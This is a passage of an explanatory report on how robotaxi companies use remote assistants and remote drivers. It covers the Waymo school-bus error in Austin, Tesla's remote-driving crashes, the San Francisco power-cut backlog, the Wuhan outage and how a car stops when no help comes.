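Remote driving plays a larger role in China. Baidu has promoted a remote cockpit for its robotaxis, with screens, a steering wheel and pedals, from which a person can take over a stuck car. Waymo told Markey that, unlike some American and Chinese competitors, it has never used remote driving.

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allow fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety staff in areas a city government has approved. The guidelines call for at least one remote staff member for every three cars, the same ratio that California considered and then apparently dropped. One person can plausibly watch three cars, so the guidelines imply a job closer to supervision than to Waymo's kind of assistance.

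Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor," a person who can approve a maneuver that the vehicle proposes and can switch off the ADS. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

Japan has required permits for Level 4 services since April 2023, and the operator must appoint someone to oversee the vehicles, either on board or remotely. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on driverless trips. Detecting a problem could be the harder duty when the car doesn't report it. The act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations.

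## Wrong answers, delay and limited view

A robotaxi can break the law even after it recognizes that it needs help, stops and reaches a trained person within seconds, because that person can give it a wrong answer. This happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

The bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, in clear weather and daylight. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no median. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus was in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended.

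The empty Waymo was heading east and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent replied, a fourth car passed on the Waymo's right. The agent answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same.

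The other drivers may have contributed to the mistake. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB's account doesn't make that connection, but it is plausible because traffic flowing past a stopped vehicle usually means that passing is legal. The first three cars also drove between the bus and the Waymo, so they may have briefly blocked the cameras' view of the stop arms.

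The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB, which had not yet determined a probable cause. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The agent's answer was certainly wrong, but investigators could still find that the wording of the question, the quality of the video or the software's reliance on the answer contributed.

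The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain this error. Delay probably doesn't explain it either, because messages between Waymo's cars and its US agents typically take 150 milliseconds each way, and the bus was still signaling after four cars had gone past. One mistake in Michigan doesn't show how accurate the agents in the Philippines are.

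### Can a car reject bad advice?

The seven companies said their ADS would not follow unsafe advice. Zoox gave the broadest assurance, promising that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality." Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances.

The companies' examples involve obstacles, such as the cyclist in Waymo's video or an object in the path of a Motional car. An ADS constantly tracks positions and speeds, so it can check any proposed path for a collision, whoever proposed it. In Austin, that check would probably have found nothing wrong, because the Waymo's lane was clear enough to drive in. Driving on was illegal because of the lights and stop arms, which the ADS had requested help with. The software remedy in recall 25E084, which makes cars wait for buses with active signals, does not help if the ADS accepts an agent's answer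 that the signals are off.

The ADS could still protect itself by treating the answer as evidence instead of as the final word. Suppose it puts the probability of active signals at 90 percent before it sends the question, and agents get such questions wrong once in 100 times. After a "No," the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99)

or about 8 percent. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1 percent, so it should keep waiting. If the ADS had started at 30 percent, the same "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.4 percent, and the car could go. Software that simply obeys the answer would go in both cases. Waymo has not disclosed how its ADS weighs an agent's answer against its own estimate.

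The car could also ask a second agent, but both agents would see the same video and question, so whatever misled the first could easily mislead the second. If their mistakes were independent, two agents who are each wrong once in 100 times would both be wrong only once in 10,000, but the real figure would probably be higher. A few more seconds of video, or a view from another camera, might help more.

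Even very accurate agents will make some mistakes in a large fleet. Waymo's Mauricio Peña told CBS News in January that the company's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If the cars met 3,000 a week, agents answered a question in a tenth of those encounters, and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, agents would give a wrong answer about every three weeks. A mistaken "Yes" only makes the car wait, so not every wrong answer is dangerous.

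### Why trained people misread a scene

A remote agent joins a scene partway through and may miss cues that a driver on the scene could notice, such as a school bus slowing down, its yellow warning lights and the children at the curb. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps that experts expect the remote operator to take before sending any instruction, which are to receive and confirm a notification, connect to the vehicle and assess the situation. One expert pointed out that remote operation makes financial sense only if staff use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring the fleet. The operator then has to drop that work and understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

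Expectations also affect what people notice. People searching X-ray images for weapons, for example, miss a larger share when weapons are rare. Waymo's cars can send requests even when they could confidently proceed, so its agents may see many harmless scenes for every dangerous one.

Suppose the signals are active in only one of every 50 requests about a school bus. An agent glances at the video and sees something ten times as likely with active signals as without them. The odds of active signals rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of only 17 percent. An agent who picks the likelier answer will say "No," even though the video made active signals more likely. Because a missed signal is so much worse than a needless wait, the agent should answer "Yes" or keep looking. Companies could counteract the effect of this rarity by mixing recorded scenes with active signals into the agents' work.

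Agents may also feel pressure to be quick. Waymo measures their handling time as well as their correctness, according to the letters published with Interiano's, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Both companies have good reason to measure speed, because a stopped car can block traffic. But an agent who answers a second or two sooner may miss the stop arm.

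The question in Austin was also poorly designed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" did not show which part the agent was rejecting. Leading questions usually push people toward agreeing, which here would have produced the right answer. But an agent might assume that the car would have detected flashing lights by itself, and take the question as a hint that there were none. It would be safer to ask the agent to describe the lights and the stop arms separately, with a "can't tell" option that keeps the car waiting.

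Video may also show a remote agent less detail than a person at the scene would see. A picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees has about 21 pixels per degree, while a person with normal eyesight can distinguish roughly 60 points per degree. In that picture, a stop arm 45 centimeters wide and 30 meters away would be about 18 pixels across, before video compression blurs it further. These figures are illustrative, and Waymo's agents may have a sharper picture. Strobing lights are dark between flashes, so a video that freezes or stutters can show them as off. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the Austin school district on tests to better understand how stop-arm lights behave.

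Waymo withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake, which makes sense if the agent was careless. But if a blurry picture or a confusing question caused the mistake, the next agent is likely to repeat it. Aurora says its investigations of user errors can lead to changes in the tools its staff use. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training, which could at least show whether other agents make the same error.

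### Experiments with remote operators

Researchers have begun to test which tools help remote staff. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people help automated vehicles at roadworks, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. Each person guided the vehicles using path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance. Because everyone used all three methods, a difference between them can't simply come from one group being more skilled than another.

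A study of this size can compare interfaces, but it is too small to measure how often rare mistakes happen. If each of the 23 people had handled 40 requests, an error that occurs once in 1,000 requests would probably appear once or not at all among the 920 total. The same error would matter a great deal in a fleet that sends thousands of requests.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people supervising ground vehicles and aircraft who had to notice rare hazards. Some received visual cues, some received touch cues, and some received both. Touch cues, with or without visual ones, improved overall awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not increase workload. Workload rose and fell with the demands of the situation, whichever cues people received.

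These results are promising for staff who watch vehicles continuously, because a touch cue could draw their attention to a car that has not requested help. They are less relevant to an agent who is already looking at the right bus. The study measured awareness with SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding. Someone who confidently misreads a scene could give themselves a high rating, so the scores don't show how often participants would have answered questions correctly.

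### Latency is a small part of the delay

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent, not counting the time the agent spends thinking. The figures below come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure given | No figure given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
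| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | No figure given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No figure given |
| Tesla | No figure given | No figure given |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US agents, 250 for agents abroad | No figure given |
| Zoox | No figure given | 333 milliseconds |

Waymo told Markey that latency depends much less on physical distance than on the route a message takes through the network. Its American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the extra 100 milliseconds for overseas agents undermines this argument. Both have a point, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, while the roughly 11,000 kilometers between San Francisco and Manila add at least 55, about half of the extra latency.

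The agent's thinking time matters much more than the message delay, wherever the agent is. If an answer takes five seconds, messages to and from a Waymo agent abroad account for half a second, and moving the agent to the United States would save 0.2 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 7 meters in 0.25 seconds and about 145 meters in five seconds.

### When delay is dangerous

Delay is most dangerous in remote driving, because the driver has to keep correcting the car's course. By the time the video arrives, the car has moved, and it moves further before the driver's command reaches it. If the car drifts to the right, the driver steers left, sees no change yet and steers further left. The car then swings too far left.

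A simple model shows how much this slows the driver down. Let y be the car's distance from its intended line and τ the total delay, including the driver's reaction time. The driver reduces y at a rate that depends on where the car was τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −y(t − τ)/T

where T is roughly the time that a correction takes. The car returns to its line without swinging past it only if T is at least about 2.7 times τ. A driver inside the car who reacts in 0.3 seconds can correct an error in about 0.8 seconds. If the connection adds another half second, the correction takes about 2.2 seconds. At 65 mph, the car travels 63 meters in that time instead of 24. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph for remote driving, it travels about 10 meters instead of 4.

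Markey's office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues that suggests a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance.

A car that has stopped to wait for advice can usually wait another second, but delay is dangerous if the scene changes between when the agent sees it and when the car acts. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 34 meters in five seconds, so a lane that was empty in the agent's video may be occupied when the car pulls out. The ADS can catch this with its own collision check. It has more trouble catching a change in something it couldn't determine itself, such as a bus turning on its lights just after the agent has answered.

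In an imminent collision, even a fast answer from a remote agent would come too late. The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, which takes about 0.7 seconds on dry asphalt. Sending a picture to Michigan and an answer back would have taken 0.3 seconds, not counting the agent's reaction time. Waymo says its help requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions, and the NTSB's account mentions the agent only after the impact.

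### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Five of Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA involve a car that a person was driving remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarizes a later Electrek article, adds two from August 2026.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
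|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after driving up a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The only reported injury was in the first crash. According to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, a Tesla safety monitor in the car requested help because the car would not move forward, then suffered minor injuries when the remote driver hit the fence. A monitor was also in the car during the January crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both monitors were behind the wheel, but WIRED reports that they were in the passenger seat. The difference matters because a monitor behind the wheel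 would have had a brake pedal.

All five cars hit something stationary, which suggests that the remote drivers had trouble judging what was around the cars. Delay could have contributed to the two faster crashes, because a car moves about 2 meters in half a second at 9 mph, compared with only 9 centimeters at 0.4 mph. In Dallas, the car was squeezing between a concrete mixer truck and the SUV, so a few centimeters may have mattered, but a misjudged gap seems a more likely cause than a slow connection. In Houston, the stump was hidden, and someone standing beside the car might have missed it too.

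The crashes also raise the question of why the cars did not stop themselves. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, experts describe remote driving in which the vehicle monitors the commands and can intervene if something goes wrong. Tesla told Markey that remote commands work only within a "carefully validated safety envelope." A car still drove into a fence, although the speed limit probably made the crash less severe.

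Electrek stresses that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only about incidents such as crashes. Tesla doesn't disclose how many times its remote drivers have taken over in total. Five crashes would be an alarming 10 percent if they had taken over 50 times, but 0.1 percent if they had taken over 5,000 times.

The five cases were about 14 percent of Tesla's 36 robotaxi reports in NHTSA's September data. By late November the total had grown to 43, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which gives no separate figure for remote driving.

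Two of the crashes happened before Tesla wrote to Markey in March 2026. He had asked all seven companies to describe any crash or near miss to which remote staff had contributed. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter, and details of the crashes became public only in May, when the company stopped redacting its crash reports. Waymo, which replied five weeks after the error in Austin, treated its answer as confidential, as did May Mobility. Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Only Motional said outright that it had had no such crash or near miss.

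These cases are hard to find in NHTSA's data. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote, so a search of that field alone would have missed the crashes into the fence and the barricade. The field also doesn't distinguish people who drive the car remotely from those who only advise it. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road safety institute, asked the agency in April to record the two separately and define them carefully.

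A Waymo report from January 2024, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, shows why a separate entry for remote assistance would help. A car that had stopped at an intersection in San Francisco began to move forward while the light was red, and a moped rider fell and slid in front of it without touching it. With that entry, anyone searching the data could tell at once whether an agent had been advising the car when it moved.

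## When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send so many help requests that the remote agents fell behind. Most of these requests needed only a quick confirmation, but cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections, buses and an ambulance.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city on the last Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns in the order they arrive, but it sometimes first requests confirmation from a remote agent that the car can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

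Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The cars detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

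Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first dark signals. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., so the cars may have become less certain as the streets got darker. Traffic may also have built up over the afternoon.

The trouble continued after Waymo suspended the service. Mayor Daniel Lurie had been texting Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, the locations of stuck cars. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that her teams had cleared them all before 7, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). But the city received more reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day. Some of those reports may have come in late, and Mawakana also said that her teams were still finding new cases.

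### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 "stoppage events," or about two per car. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops.

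Waymo argues that the total overstates its cars' effect on traffic because it includes stops in ordinary congestion, and it probably does include some. The company's figure of more than 7,000 dark signals "successfully traversed" may also overstate how well the cars did, because a car that waited several minutes before crossing would presumably count as a success. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than a fifth of the crossings could have involved a wait of two minutes or longer, though the real share must be lower.

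The public still doesn't know how long most of the stops lasted. Waymo at first treated even their number as confidential, and at a city hearing on March 2, 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. City records give the length of only a few stops. One city bus lost 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo was in its way.

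Waymo's hotline for emergency workers had a backlog too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A dispatcher who called at 5:43 p.m. about a car completely blocking Grant Avenue near a fire was still on hold ten minutes later. The city had a similar, smaller problem in June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

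SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount, because drivers and dispatchers had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### Did the cars lose their connection?

Early coverage suggested another explanation, that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and linked the stalled cars to the danger of losing that contact. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) still described the December cars as unable to reach a human.

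Waymo has confirmed only the surge in requests and the slow answers, and its filing doesn't mention a network failure. The surge is evidence that many cars were connected, since Waymo can count only the requests that reach it. Some cars may still have lost their signal, especially as backup batteries at cell towers often last only a few hours. A driver stuck behind a stopped car couldn't tell whether it had lost its connection or was waiting in a long queue for help.

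Koopman, the safety engineer who criticized Waymo's school bus record, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose 70 agents are on duty, as Waymo reported in February 2026. If any agent can answer any request and each answer takes an assumed 30 seconds, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. They fall behind when requests arrive faster than that.

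If 100 requests arrive each minute at random times, 50 agents are busy on average. Standard queueing formulas then predict that only about one request in 200 has to wait, usually for a second or two.

If 200 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting. The next car to send one has to wait for the agents to work through all of them, which takes

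600 ÷ 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If demand drops back to 100 requests a minute, the agents can clear only 40 waiting requests a minute, so they need another 15 minutes to catch up.

| Requests per minute, for ten minutes | Backlog at the end | Wait for the next car | Time to catch up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes | 15 minutes |
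| 300 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes | 40 minutes |

Real queues can get worse than this, because a car waiting at an intersection blocks other robotaxis, which may then send more requests. During a power cut, fewer requests than usual also resolve on their own, because the traffic light stays dark however long the car waits.

Waymo's figures suggest far fewer requests on December 20 than in the example, so the example can't be a reconstruction of that day. If each of the roughly 7,000 crossings had produced one request and half of those requests had come in a single hour, agents would have received about 58 a minute. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could handle 140 a minute.

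The agents' real capacity for these requests was probably much lower. An agent may need far longer than 30 seconds to answer a request from a dark, jammed intersection. Some agents may not have been certified for this type of request, and the team was also helping cars in other cities. If 20 agents were available and each answer took 90 seconds, they could handle only about 13 requests a minute. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent requests unrelated to the lights.

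### Why shared causes are so difficult

A single team can normally serve a large fleet efficiently because cars run into trouble at different times. In the example with 100 requests a minute, an average of 50 agents are busy at once, and that number typically varies by about 7 (the standard deviation, √50). A team of 70 is nearly three standard deviations above the average, so it is rarely overwhelmed.

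Splitting the work among ten cities, each with its own team, would lose much of this advantage. Each team would have five busy agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. For the same margin, each city would need about 12 agents, or 120 in total instead of 70.

Pooling works only if the requests are independent. A power cut, storm, earthquake or software fault causes many cars to need help at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support center when requests arrive in large batches.

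In their study, each batch comes from a single car. A car that predicts trouble simulates several ways the scene ahead could develop and sends each version to a different person, so an answer is ready when it arrives. The mathematics also applies to batches from many cars, and the researchers mention disasters as another source of batches. They prove that a queue with very large batches behaves like a reservoir, whose level jumps when a batch arrives and then drains as people work through it. They use this to calculate how many operators a center needs to keep the risk of an overload acceptably low.

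A standard formula gives a sense of the numbers. If requests arrive in batches of size B, and m agents are busy on average, the standard deviation is roughly

√(m(B + 1)/2)

For single requests, B is 1 and the formula gives √m, as before. If the same number of requests arrive in batches of 100, the standard deviation rises from 7 to about 50. Keeping the same safety margin would take about 190 agents instead of 70, even though the average workload is the same. The formula assumes that batches arrive at random and that some answers take much longer than others.

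Daw and colleagues found that remote support centers are still much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. That is plausible for ordinary days, but when traffic lights go out, a safety driver can respond without waiting in a queue for a remote operator.

An event that leaves many cars needing help can also reduce the help available. On December 20, the power cut affected Waymo's own facilities, and the crews who retrieve cars had to drive through the same traffic jams. The city's fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507, and its firefighters also had to move robotaxis.

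### The July 4 fireworks

Waymo's cars caused another large traffic jam in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, this time without a power outage. More than 100,000 people had come to the city's Independence Day festivities. Dozens of robotaxis got stuck after the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 of them blocked parking for hours in the show's only parking area, KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports.

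Waymo said severe congestion and unplanned road closures caused its robotaxis to stall on July 4, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars drove away once traffic cleared. Others ran out of battery while idling, and crews had to tow them.

A few hours of idling should not empty a full battery. The Jaguar cars that make up much of Waymo's fleet have batteries of about 90 kilowatt-hours. Assuming the computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts, two hours in traffic would take about 7 percent of a full charge. The cars that ran flat had therefore probably arrived with little charge, and Waymo could prevent some of these failures by charging its cars before a big event.

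One disabled car could also hold up several more. SFist describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one at Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving around it. Human drivers took a while to realize that the Waymos weren't going to move, and traffic backed up into the Presidio, the park beside the bridge.

The city's transit agency apologized for its own failures that night, so the cars were only one cause of the jam. Still, Lurie's letter to the state's transportation secretary blamed Waymo for much of the jam. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie cited reports that the manual override, which lets emergency workers move a car themselves, had not worked as designed.

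None of these accounts mentions a backlog of help requests. Waymo's main changes after the power cut let cars pass dark signals without waiting for an agent, but that does not help a car stuck in a traffic jam with a flat battery. Faster answers from agents would not have helped much either, because the cars often had nowhere to go.

### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, China, the shared cause was apparently a fault in the robotaxi system itself. Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026. A police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. The outage was the first reported mass robotaxi shutdown in China, according to The Republic.

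The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars stopping in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. A passenger named Lu was stuck in one for nearly two hours while trucks sped past. Lu's video shows the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

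A shortage of remote staff may not explain this. Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan, so if it met China's guideline of one remote staff member for every three cars, it had over 300 people to deal with about 100 stopped cars. However, the people who supervise the cars may not be the ones who answer passengers' calls, and a fault that stops the cars may also disable the tools staff use to help them.

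Wuhan police described the cause of the outage only as a "system failure," which could mean a fault in the cars' software, a central server or the network. More answers from remote operators might not have helped, unlike in San Francisco's power cut, when the cars could still drive but didn't get enough answers. An analyst in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* recommended stronger backup systems so that one failure can't stop so many cars.

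### Fewer requests

The easiest way to reduce a surge of requests is to stop cars from sending unnecessary ones. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. At the March hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance when they reach a dark traffic signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

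Telling the cars about a blackout helps because a signal that looks dark is more likely to be out during one. Suppose that one traffic light in 10,000 is out on a normal day, and that the cameras fail to detect one working light in 10,000. A light that looks dark is out only about half the time, so it makes sense for the car to check with a person. If half the lights in an area are out, one that looks dark is out more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the car can safely treat the intersection as a four-way stop.

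But treating an intersection as a four-way stop is wrong if a police officer is directing traffic there, as officers did at some intersections on December 20. Waymo's cars have had trouble with hand signals, so they could make this mistake more often if agents do fewer checks.

Waymo also has to notice the blackout before it can mark the region. It now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example with 200 requests a minute, an alert that ended the surge after two minutes would leave a backlog of 120 requests instead of 600. On December 20, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

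### Reserve staff

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the example, 30 more agents would be enough to keep up with 200 requests a minute. Most of them would have little to do on a normal day, so a company might prefer to train other employees to step in. Those employees would have to start quickly, because the backlog would reach 900 requests if they took 15 minutes to log in.

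Reserve staff will become more important as fleets grow. Ordinary requests may grow more slowly than the fleet if cars need less help per mile, but if a power cut affects every car in a district, doubling the number of cars there doubles the surge in requests. A company that hires only for its average workload will therefore be less prepared for an emergency each year.

Emergency workers need a separate line with its own staff so that they don't have to wait when the company is busy with its cars. Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing the most urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity.

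### Instructions to the whole fleet

A company can send one instruction to hundreds of cars instead of answering each car separately. During the power cut, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He wrote on a Stanford CIS page that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately. For example, telling the fifth car in a line to go ahead doesn't help until the first one moves.

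San Francisco already sends robotaxi companies messages asking them to avoid emergency scenes. It sent two within five minutes about the fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo still blocked a fire crew. Such a message may arrive too late for a car that is already nearby, and a person or system at the company has to act on it.

Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed a federal bill that would give public officials a process for closing areas to driverless cars during emergencies. It would also require a 24-hour hotline, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Waymo already had a hotline in December, so requiring one would add little unless the bill also limited how long callers wait, as California's 30-second rule now does.

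A wrong instruction sent to the whole fleet could stop every car in the city, whereas a wrong answer from an agent leads only one car to make a mistake. The company can reduce this risk by sending the instruction to a few cars first, although that delays the response in an emergency.

### Taking cars off the road early

Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. By the company's timeline, that was around 5 p.m., nearly an hour before the suspension. Waymo could have suspended service even earlier, when the lights first went out, but its cars were coping well then, and most local power cuts probably end without such a backlog.

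Withdrawing cars works best before traffic builds up, because a car returning to its depot through a traffic jam adds to it. Waymo said it had tracked the storm of November 18, 2026, and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Some cars still got stuck on flooded streets that morning, but the smaller fleet limited how many could need help.

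Smith accepts restrictions during major events as a short-term measure but not as a permanent solution. He told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. As more people rely on robotaxis, more will lose their ride when a company withdraws its fleet. For a fireworks show, the city and the company could at least agree on street closures and pickup points weeks ahead.

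Companies would have no time to withdraw their cars before an earthquake. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle one, given what happened in a power cut. San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to make companies write emergency plans, expand them as their fleets grow, and test them in exercises with the city. A useful exercise would include the loss of the mobile network, which would stop both agents' answers and instructions to the fleet from reaching the cars.

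## Stopping when no help comes

A robotaxi that loses its mobile connection can still detect the road, steer and brake. But it can no longer request advice or receive word that the police have closed a street, so it shouldn't keep driving indefinitely. A broken sensor is more serious, because the car may not detect everything around it. In both cases the ADS has to choose a place to stop and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state described earlier.

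### Choosing a place to stop

The ADS can drive on to a safe place, pull over nearby or stop in its lane.

Continuing to a parking lot or depot is the most demanding way to stop. The sensors and computers have to work well enough for normal driving, and the map has to include a place where the car can stand for an hour without getting in anyone's way. Losing the connection does not by itself affect any of these.

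Pulling over requires less driving, but the car needs a free stretch of curb or shoulder. It also needs sensors that cover its sides and rear, because it may have to cross another lane. A good map also helps, since a gap at the curb may be a bus stop or the entrance to a fire station.

Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes. That makes it the last resort after a serious failure, but it leaves the car where other drivers don't expect it.

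Suppose a failed sensor makes each mile of driving 20 times as dangerous as usual, the nearest exit is a mile away, and each minute stopped in a freeway lane is as dangerous as 10 ordinary miles. Driving to the exit is then as dangerous as stopping in the lane for two minutes, so the car should drive on unless someone can move it sooner than that. However, an ADS with a failed sensor may have trouble estimating its own risk.

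The ADS also has to decide when a connection counts as lost. A car going 30 mph takes about 30 seconds to cross a 400-meter tunnel. If it pulled over after ten seconds without a signal, it would stop inside the tunnel, where it might never reconnect. Waiting longer avoids this, but the car then drives for longer without new instructions.

### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how they plan for a failed or weak connection. The table summarizes the letters published with Interiano's.

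| Company | What the vehicle does without a connection or an answer |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Comes to a "safe state" if it loses all connection |
| Tesla | Not described |
| Waymo | Keeps driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over |
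| Zoox | Can operate without a connection and pull over by itself |

None of the letters gives a time limit for finding a place to stop or describes what happens if there is nowhere to stop. Nuro's "safe state" could include a stop in a traffic lane.

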